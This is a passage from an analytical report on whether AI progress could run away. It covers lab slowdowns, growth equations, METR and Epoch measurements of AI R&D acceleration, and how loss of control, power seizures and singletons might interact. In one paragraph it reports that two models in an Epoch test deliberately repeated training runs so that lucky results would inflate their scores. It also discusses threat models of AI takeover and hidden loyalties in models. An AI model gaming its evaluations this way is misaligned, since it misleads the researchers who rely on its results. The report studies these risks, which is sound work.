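Social pressure may have contributed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes public warnings by former researchers and resignations by employees in the weeks before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a staff meeting about the possibility of a voluntary pause joined by rival companies. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it may have had practical reasons to slow down too.

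The announcements of 30 November fit Jedlička's idea better, because they concern machines that nobody has built yet. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

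In a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. OpenAI's proposed limits do not yet bind anyone, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist has also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

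On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. This makes it the clearest case of a company changing its schedule because of what it expects to happen. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

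Sceptics doubt that Anthropic lost much from the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date, that an October filing for investors had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that new Claude models came out in September and November as usual.

Even a complete six-week stop would be small compared with the recent acceleration. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year with six weeks lost would still bring about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old rate.

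Amodei has proposed a law that could do more. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. However fast AI research became, a chain of such models could then advance by at most four to six generations a year. This is closer to the kind of resistance that can stop a runaway, because the wait holds back more progress as research speeds up. Companies might get around it by improving their models in many small steps. Amodei considers stopping development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

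The expectation of much more powerful AI has also attracted money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, the largest such sale on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though index funds had to buy them that day. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Investors are paying for current products as well as future ones, but the expectation has probably sped up AI development more than it has slowed it.

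Courts and protesters have had less effect so far. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit concerns past conduct, though a costly judgment could change how companies run their tests. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *Страх от загуба на контрол*, mentions a more ambitious suit that seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. Neither suit had halted development by early December.

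The protests Jedlička lists are hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. He accepts that these protests are too small to stop the technology from spreading. The surveys he cites on jobs, trust and regulation show that the public is conflicted, but they do not show a mass movement.

None of these responses has changed the course of AI development. They have delayed two companies by some weeks and moved staff and money into safety, but both companies have kept releasing frontier models. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments that it may not keep.

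The opposition with the most direct effect came from inside an AI company. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. Employees who want to slow development may have more influence now than they will once AI systems do most of the research.

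## Whether AI progress runs away

A sudden takeover by machines requires them to improve faster than people can check them. A singleton is easiest to establish if one AI project gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up. Without runaway AI progress, both would lack their usual cause. Gradual disempowerment and an upheaval over the prospect of superintelligence could still happen, but people would have more time to deal with them.

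### What a runaway is

A simple equation describes growth that feeds on itself:

dx/dt = g·x<sup>p</sup>

Here x is the capability of AI, g sets the initial pace of growth, and p describes how strongly existing capability helps to produce more. If x starts at 1 and g is 0.05 a year, capability grows at 5% a year at first, whatever p is, but its later growth depends on p.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
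|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 40 | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite |

When p is 0.5, the square root of x rises by 0.025 a year, so it goes from 1 to 2 in 40 years, and x reaches 4. When p is 1, growth is exponential, and x reaches about 7.4 in the same time. When p is 1.5, one divided by the square root of x falls by 0.025 a year, so it goes from 1 to zero in 40 years, and x becomes infinite.

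At p = 1, every doubling takes about 14 years. At p = 1.5, the first takes 11.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 5.9, and doubling times keep shrinking so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Growth runs away in this sense whenever p is greater than 1.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before year 40. It leaves out energy, factories, raw materials and resistance from society, at least one of which would slow growth. The equation can't be used to predict what happens after it fails.

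That date is also very sensitive to small errors. If p is 1.2 instead of 1.5, x becomes infinite after 100 years instead of 40. After the first ten years, though, x would be 1.69 if p is 1.2 and 1.78 if p is 1.5. A forecaster who had ten years of data and measured capability 5% too high could get the date wrong by sixty years.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, which had been growing faster than exponentially. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this forecast to warn against assuming that rapid growth will last.

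Forecasts like Kurzweil's fit a curve to a list of milestones from the whole history of life. Such lists may favour recent events, which would tend to put the predicted date of the singularity soon after the forecaster drew up the list, whenever that was.

### Three loops that might run away

A better approach is to look for the mechanism that would make p greater than 1. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, identifies three feedback loops and estimates the chance that each could sustain accelerating progress by itself.

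| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and other software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to produce enough of them | About 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

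The software loop will probably start first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data themselves. It would also be the fastest, but it is the least likely to keep accelerating. The chip production loop is the most likely to keep accelerating, but it needs advanced robots, and institutions would have years of warning. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 90% chance that progress would accelerate once all three loops are running. All these odds apply only if AI has fully automated the work, and they leave out the effects of regulation and war.

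Whether a loop runs away depends on how much a doubling of research improves capability. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research produces r doublings of capability, and that AI does the research, so doubling capability doubles the amount of research done each year. The exponent in the growth equation is then p = 2 − 1/r, which is greater than 1 whenever r is greater than 1.

For software, Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of about 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates gently. At 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long, and the feedback loop soon weakens. The range includes both outcomes, which is why the odds are close to even.

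For chip production, r is about 1 if materials don't run out, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Any improvement in the robots raises r.

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how far each loop could go before it reached physical limits. They measure this in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. Software might add about 13 orders of magnitude, which they compare to four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chips might add another two such jumps, and producing more chips might add between two and five.

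AI progress could also become much faster without running away. If AI systems replaced human researchers and made progress ten times faster, and the speed then stayed constant, p would not be greater than 1. But a decade of progress would take a year, less time than most governments need to write and pass a law. A single large jump in speed would be abrupt enough for many second breaks.

### The case that growth will slow

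Thorstad is willing to assume that AI will approach human intelligence, but he denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect it to keep improving at an accelerating rate until it exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

His most important argument is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that self-improving machines face a similar difficulty, because tasks get harder as the engineers get smarter. If the difficulty grows as fast as the engineers' ability, there will be no explosion.

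Thorstad's best example is Moore's Law. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, so companies kept pace with the law only by doing about eighteen times as much research.

The same figures, however, provide the best reply. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while an eighteenfold increase in research is just over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore bought about five doublings of transistors. Davidson and colleagues give about the same figure for the computing power that a dollar buys. Ideas did become harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved. That made little difference while humans did the research, because better chips did not produce more engineers. If AI running on the chips did it, each improvement would add far more researchers than the next one required. (New drugs do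 not discover further drugs, so medicine has no such loop.)

This reply is strong but incomplete. The eighteenfold increase included money for equipment as well as thinking, and AI would supply only the thinking. Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for using a single early success in computing to support a claim about growth over many generations of machines. The same criticism applies here, since transistors are already only about ten atoms wide and the returns between 1971 and 2014 might not continue over many more orders of magnitude.

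Thorstad's second argument concerns bottlenecks. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Training runs and experiments take computer time, and factories take time to build. Such bottlenecks are probably the best reason to expect a software loop to stall. They limit the speed-up to a fixed multiple, but that multiple can be large, and developers have a strong incentive to work on whatever is slowing them down.

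He also argues that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. Researchers have applied exponentially more computing to chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, and obtained roughly linear gains. But whether gains look linear depends on the units. Chess ratings are designed so that a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and an 800-point lead about a hundred. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Davidson and colleagues accept that equal steps in AI capability have needed exponentially growing inputs, but argue that inputs would grow even faster than that if AI supplied them and r were greater than 1.

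Thorstad's arguments are most convincing against an explosion that continues for many orders of magnitude. They are less convincing against one or two jumps the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 in quick succession, which might be enough for a second break.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are sceptical for a different reason. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Hospitals, courts and banks have good reasons to adopt AI cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

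That argument is persuasive about the economy as a whole, but a software loop requires adoption only inside a few AI companies, whose staff are the most eager users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Slow adoption elsewhere would not stop this loop, though it might well delay the chip production loop, which depends on mines, power stations and building sites.

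Slow adoption can also make a second break more abrupt. A regulator that takes ten years to learn to use AI will probably take about as long to learn to supervise it. If AI companies get much faster while everybody else changes at the usual pace, more generations of AI will pass before institutions respond.

### How fast AI companies are improving their models

In late 2026, forecasters could for the first time check these arguments against measurements from inside the leading companies. The most detailed measurements are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to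 2.8). METR is less certain of its overall estimate, a rough doubling on well-specified tasks, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of it comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors.) Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR does not think they explain why it lasted.

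Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence that would best show whether a runaway has begun could also speed one up. Public models provide weaker evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at those models could see a single jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change in pace.

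Rodriguez describes the line on the chart of scores as becoming about twice as steep around October 2025. This doubling of speed does not yet amount to a runaway, in which the line would keep getting steeper. If it was a one-off jump, the line would stay straight after the bend, and one year is too short to tell which is happening.

Staff reports suggest that something is holding back the overall pace. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that staff using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. People often misjudge their own productivity, but suppose they were right. AI that made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged would double the overall pace. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the overall pace would be only about 2.2 times the original. To go much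 faster, Anthropic would need AI to take over other parts of the work.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would block further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. Both METR and McCandlish say AI is still mainly assisting human researchers. The estimates by Davidson and colleagues assume AI does all the work, so the 2026 figures do not directly test them.

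Counts of code are no easier to interpret. In a July note for METR (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa considered Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. One explanation is that AI speeds up coding at least 23-fold, but researchers spend the time they save on other things they need. Another is that AI speeds up coding only about fourfold, and researchers now spend nearly all their time on it because it yields so much. Kwa argued that individual researchers had probably become more than twice as productive in either case, but the two explanations imply very different bottlenecks.

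Google DeepMind reported a different result in October, in the safety report for its model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's working code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

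The increase from 0.091 to 0.118 is about 30%, and a real speed-up of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance in half a year of data, though people have cited this result as evidence against acceleration. A 30% speed-up would also match the lowest figure that METR considers plausible for Anthropic. The two reports are therefore compatible, although Google had probably accelerated less than Anthropic.

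By the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting self-improvement for the recent leap in his company's models, according to an interview summarised in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Google had released several models since the October report, so the situation may have changed. But Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had talked about the start of recursive self-improvement in the same week that the October report found no significant acceleration. Executives who are selling a model have a reason to describe it this way, so Kavukcuoglu's remarks should count for less than a new measurement would.

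### Whether AI can do the research alone

Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole research project without help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models to invent a training technique that would do as well as one human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. In the researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each of the two models tested had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

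GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. It seems to have copied earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that lucky results would inflate their scores, and their reasoning shows that this was deliberate. A company that relied on such research would need people to check every result, which would take up much of the time saved.

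Two newer models failed to match the paper's results even though they had probably seen it in training, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too. However, the test covers only one invention, and stronger models have appeared since. It also measures whether AI can replace researchers, whereas METR measured how quickly Anthropic's researchers progress with AI's help. AI can double a human team's speed without being able to do the team's job.

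METR's own tests suggest that AI models still lack good research judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. If research depends on such judgement, the lack of it could remain a bottleneck even after machines do all the coding.

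Models improve much faster on tasks that a computer can check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

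A fixed doubling time corresponds to p = 1, which is fast exponential growth but no runaway. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how much a doubling of the time horizon adds to a model's value as a researcher. Going from one hour to two may matter very little, while going from one week to two might allow a model to finish a whole experiment without help.

Real research is also messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI measured that agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks roughly a tenth as long as METR's best figure. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam, who thinks forecasts based on METR's chart are far too high, adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80%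 success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

He is probably right about the level, but the evidence on growth is more mixed. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, a higher rate than they had managed in March on tasks half as long, so their horizon more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend it would have almost quadrupled, but even the slower pace would soon change how a research team works.

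### What would settle the matter

Several companies could publish a single index of capability for all their models, including unreleased ones, along with the computing power and staff behind each model. If Anthropic's line stays at its new slope for another two years, AI will have greatly sped up research without making progress run away. If the slope doubles again, in less time than the first doubling took, p is probably greater than 1.

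An experiment could identify the cause. A company could restrict some randomly chosen research teams to last year's models for three months and compare their progress with that of the other teams. The company would sacrifice a lot, since OpenAI's median researcher would rather lose 30% of the team's computing power than go without the best coding agents for that long. But the experiment would be more informative than asking people how productive they feel.

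Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat its test. The results to watch for are whether a model invents a method as good as the human one and whether it honestly reports how it did so. Until models can do both, people have to stay involved in the research, and the time they need to check the work limits how fast the research can go.

Clear evidence that AI progress is running away may come late. After ten years in the first table, capability is only 8% higher at p = 1.5 than at p = 1, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. After thirty years, capability is more than three times as high, but only ten years remain before the equation breaks down.

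## Whether one break brings the others

Some second singularities could probably happen only after a takeoff, while others do not need one and might even prevent it.

| Break | Does it need a takeoff? | What would a takeoff change? | Could it prevent a takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control | Almost certainly, because the machines need a large lead | It could give them that lead | Only if the machines chose not to build better ones |
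| Gradual disempowerment | No, AI as capable as a good official is enough | Each step would come faster | Probably not |
| Seizure of power in one state | No | Plotters would have better tools, and opponents less time | Perhaps, if the new ruler banned research that threatened him |
| Singleton | Usually, unless states create one by treaty | One project might gain a lead that nobody could close | Yes, because it would have no rivals to race against |
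| End of wage income | No | Few tasks, if any, would be left for people | Only through the public's reaction |
| Social upheaval over AI | No, people only have to expect one | The danger would be harder to dismiss | Yes, though it could also hasten one |

A singleton could prevent a takeoff or result from one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build human-level AI would become a de facto world government.

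Some breaks lead directly to others. *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025) predicts that once machines can do almost every job, most people will lose their wages and therefore their power, leaving them at the mercy of the few who own the machines.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson described how computer copies of human brains could affect both wages and control. Even if the copies only matched people at most mental tasks, the economy would grow far faster and wages would rise or fall quickly. Organisations would then put sped-up machine minds in key positions, which would "marginalize slow bureaucratic human committees, regulators, and the like".

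Hanson did not expect this to end in violence. He wrote that short people trade with, befriend and marry tall people, and so do not conspire to murder them. He thought robots that were well integrated into the economy would be equally unlikely to exterminate humans. His argument is a good reason to doubt that one break must bring all the others. It is more convincing for copies of human minds than for AI systems that may have picked up unintended goals in training, and it does not rule out humans losing influence peacefully.

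### Research and institutions at different speeds

The main argument that the breaks would come together is about timing. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while much of politics still runs on its usual schedule. Governments would have to deal with new weapons, automated armies, claims to resources in space and the rights of digital minds within the same few terms of office.

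The argument starts from the growth of research effort, which is about 4% a year for humans. AI models become about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these multiply AI research effort by at least 25 a year. That makes little difference while AI does a tiny share of research, but if AI and human effort are equal at the start of a year, total research effort will be about 13 times as large by the end of it.

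Progress would speed up less than research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, or nearly a doubling every year. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, research effort still rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

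These margins are so wide that the growth rates could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. The weak point is the assumption that AI can do nearly all the thinking in research, since in late 2026 it was still mainly assisting researchers. The allowance for experiments is also little more than a guess.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show how speed affects decisions by imagining the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks" if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

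If everything sped up equally, nobody would notice. Problems would arise if technology sped up while people still thought, learned and voted at the usual pace. If technology advanced ten times faster, people would have as little time to respond to each change as if everyone in the twentieth century had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A four-year presidential term would contain forty years of technological change at the old rate.

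AI could speed up institutions too, by forecasting the effects of a policy or monitoring compliance with a treaty. Two governments could even negotiate through AI delegates that knew their secrets and then forgot everything except the final agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such tools might help a great deal. But they point out that officials in sensitive posts cannot easily use the best models, that politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty, and that a human still has to understand the advice and decide whether to trust it.

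The reply holds for delays that consist of work, such as drafting a law or reading ten thousand objections to it, which AI can safely speed up. Other delays, such as notice periods, second votes and appeals, are deliberate. They give people time to spot a bad decision and organise against it. A government could shorten them to keep up with technology, but that would weaken a safeguard and help anyone who wanted to seize power.

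Competition may push governments to do it anyway. In *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson imagines a new kind of economy taking over within about five years. He expects it to grow first where businesses can go ahead without waiting, or persuade a few decision-makers to change the rules quickly. Places that need years of consultation would fall behind. He adds that governments must be able to commit to keeping the new rules, which gives them some reason to preserve courts and constitutions.

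The mismatch in speed makes institutions worse at responding to all of the breaks, though it does not cause any particular one. For example, a country struggling with mass unemployment might have little attention left for a minister quietly automating the army.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

A takeoff would make several breaks more likely, so they would happen together more often than if they were independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeoff has a probability of 0.5. The probability that people lose control is 0.2 with a takeoff and 0.05 without one. The probability that somebody seizes power is 0.3 with a takeoff and 0.1 without one. Suppose also that neither event directly affects the other.

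| | With a takeoff | Without a takeoff | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Somebody seizes power | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both happen | 6% | 0.5% | 3.25% |

If the two breaks were unrelated, the overall chance of both would be 12.5% of 20%, or 2.5%. The shared cause raises it to 3.25%. It also raises the chance of avoiding both from 70% to 70.75%, because both breaks are less likely without a takeoff.

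Although a takeoff quadruples one risk and triples the other, this shared cause raises the chance of both breaks by only three-quarters of a percentage point. A direct link between the breaks can matter more. Suppose that a ruler who has seized power tends to hand his ministries and armies to AI without proper checks, so that after a takeoff people lose control 40% of the time when somebody has seized power, but still 20% of the time overall. The chance of both breaks is then 6.25%, two and a half times what it would be if they were unrelated. A claim that the breaks are closely connected therefore needs evidence that one makes the others more likely, as well as evidence that a takeoff makes each of them more likely.

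Still, addressing a shared cause can reduce several risks at once. If governments reduced the probability of a takeoff from 0.5 to 0.3, the chance of losing control would drop from 12.5% to 9.5%, the chance of a seizure of power from 20% to 16%, and the chance of both from 3.25% to 2.15%. Even ruling out a takeoff would leave a 10% chance of a seizure, half the original risk, because plotters could seize power with weaker machines.

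### When breaks exclude each other

The table counts a seizure of power even if machines later take control from whoever seized it. But people who have permanently lost control cannot rule anyone, so at most one of the two breaks can last, even though they share a cause. If machines always end up in control when both happen, the chance that a human ruler stays in power falls from 20% to 16.75%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems will arrive before a superintelligence can solve them. They are replying to the view that only the machines' goals matter. On that view, a superintelligence with bad goals would take over and make every other problem irrelevant, while people could ask one with good goals to solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of a human power grab to come before that of an AI takeover, since it will be easier for AI to help people who already have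 power than to seize power alone. A later superintelligence could not undo the power grab, because the people who had seized power would be giving it orders.

This seems right as long as the superintelligence obeys its owners. If it served the public instead, it might refuse those orders, but people who had seized power with AI would have good reason to stop anyone from building such a machine.

A social upheaval can also prevent other breaks. If it stopped AI development early enough, people would keep their jobs and no machine would take over. But if it ended in emergency rule, it might stop AI development and still leave a few people in permanent control.

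### Safeguards that work against each other

The clearest conflict is over how many companies should build the most powerful AI. Some AI governance plans would merge the leading Western efforts into one closely held project, so that nobody would skip safety work to beat a competitor. *AI centralization and the one ring*, which argues mostly against concentrating power, concedes that many developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

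A single project would also make a coup easier than several competing projects would. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), it could more easily keep its best systems to itself, because it would not have to sell them to keep up with competitors. Fewer outside experts could detect a hidden loyalty in its models. It would also work more closely with the American government, so the two would be less able to check each other. Competing companies have to sell their models to survive. Rules could require a single project to share access and submit to inspection, but the government could repeal those rules once the project was powerful.

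In the earlier figures, people lose control after a takeoff with probability 0.2 and somebody seizes power with probability 0.3, so the chance of at least one break is 44%. If a single project cuts the probability of losing control to 0.15 but raises the probability of a seizure of power to 0.4, the chance of at least one break rises to 49%. It stays at 44% if the probability of a seizure rises only to about 0.34. For someone who considers the two equally bad, a modest gain in safety can therefore justify only a small increase in the danger of a coup.

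Forethought doubts that the gain would be large. Regulation could restrain Western developers without merging them, and competition can improve safety when companies scrutinise each other's systems. China would probably respond to a merger by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the models. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it considers the question very unclear.

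Other safeguards have similar drawbacks. Better surveillance could catch a terrorist with an engineered virus or a group plotting a coup, but it would also help a dictator find his critics. Giving AI systems legal rights might reduce their reasons to deceive people, since they could pursue some of their aims openly, but it would also give them more legitimate power, which they could use to take still more. Even slowing AI down has a drawback if only responsible countries do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting the fastest period sooner could make it more manageable, since developers would have fewer improvements left to make all at once. That would reduce the mismatch in speed but leave less time to prepare.

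Some measures help with several breaks at once. The United States and China could agree now that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the gains to a one-in-five chance of all of them. Such a deal would weaken the incentive to race and limit the winner's power. It has to come early, because a country that had already won would have little reason to sign. The two countries would also need a way to make their promises credible.

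### What followed farming and industry

The shifts to farming and to industry are two earlier changes of roughly the right size to compare with a technological singularity. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided the past two million years into three periods, each with its own steady growth rate. In his preferred version of the model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Industry is still taking over from farming, and the economy now doubles about every 15 years. In a later article for IEEE Spectrum, he calls both changes singularities because each took much less time than the old economy had needed to double.

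Hanson estimated that farming made growth about 250 times faster and industry about 60 times faster. If a third change sped up growth by a factor in that range, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson gives a week to a month, which does not follow from those factors. He doesn't claim that such a change is certain, but says it would be foolish to ignore the pattern.

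Farming also transformed who ruled whom, but very slowly. Borcan, Olsson and Putterman (2014), in *State History and Economic Development*, date the first states to 3500 BC, some 4,500 years after people first settled to farm. Their *Transition to agriculture and first state presence* starts from the common observation that farming usually came first in regions where states emerged. The anthropologist David Graeber, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Transition from Foraging to Farming Societies*, denied that even the way people got their food changed suddenly, since the switch typically took about 3,000 years. That is short compared with 224,000 years but longer than any institution needs to respond, so farming would fail this report's test of abruptness.

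The delay also varied from place to place. *The Origins of States* describes research by Schönholzer and François that compares regions where farming began at about the same time. On the Kachi Plain, in what is now Pakistan, people could not easily leave, and organised conflict and inequality followed soon after farming. In the wet middle Ganges, where people could move away, conflict and inequality took another 3,000 years to appear. Farming alone did not determine how soon they appeared. The chance to leave seems to have protected people for a long time, and a singleton would remove that chance.

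Industry brought political changes sooner. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) examines thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and finds that railways greatly increased the size of armies by letting states move and supply far more soldiers. It finds little evidence that the French Revolution, the more familiar explanation, was a turning point in how many people states mobilised. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made mass armies less attractive again. A technology can therefore cause a major political change that later technology undoes, and such a change would fail the test of lock-in.

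The spread of voting rights is weaker evidence that one break brings others. Britain industrialised first but did not let nearly all men vote until 1918. France had done so in 1848, and most white men in the United States could vote by the 1850s, when farming was still the main occupation in both countries. Industry may have made a wide franchise more likely, but it was not necessary for one and did not bring one quickly.

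| Economic change | Political change | Delay | Doublings of the new economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, from about 8000 BC | First states, about 3500 BC | About 4,500 years | About 5 |
| Industry, from about 1730 | Vote for nearly all British men, 1918 | About 190 years | About 4 |
| Railways, from 1830 | Armies of a million or more, by 1870 | About 40 years | Fewer than 1 |

These dates are rough, and different dates would give different delays. The growth figures are also uncertain. One participant in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a model of long-run growth, thought the data were so bad that sophisticated mathematics might add little to ordinary debate.

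Even so, the table raises the most important question about a third change, which is whether political delays shorten as the economy speeds up. If politics takes four or five doublings to catch up, an economy that doubled every month would produce new kinds of states within half a year. If the delay depends on how long people take to learn, organise and replace their leaders, politics might need decades, and the economy would double hundreds of times in that time. The two past cases are not enough to answer this, because in both, whole generations grew up in the new economy before the political change was complete. Neither shows how people cope when everything changes within one lifetime.

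History therefore supports a loose link between breaks. Large economic changes led to new forms of power, but the delays varied widely and local conditions affected what followed. There is no historical example of one invention causing several breaks within a few years of each other.

### The "Save 2050" hypothesis

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, August 2026) suggests that singularities in AI, the urban economy and the environment may occur in the same historical period. It treats the three as separate events, connected because they all depend on the same flows of technology, output and energy.

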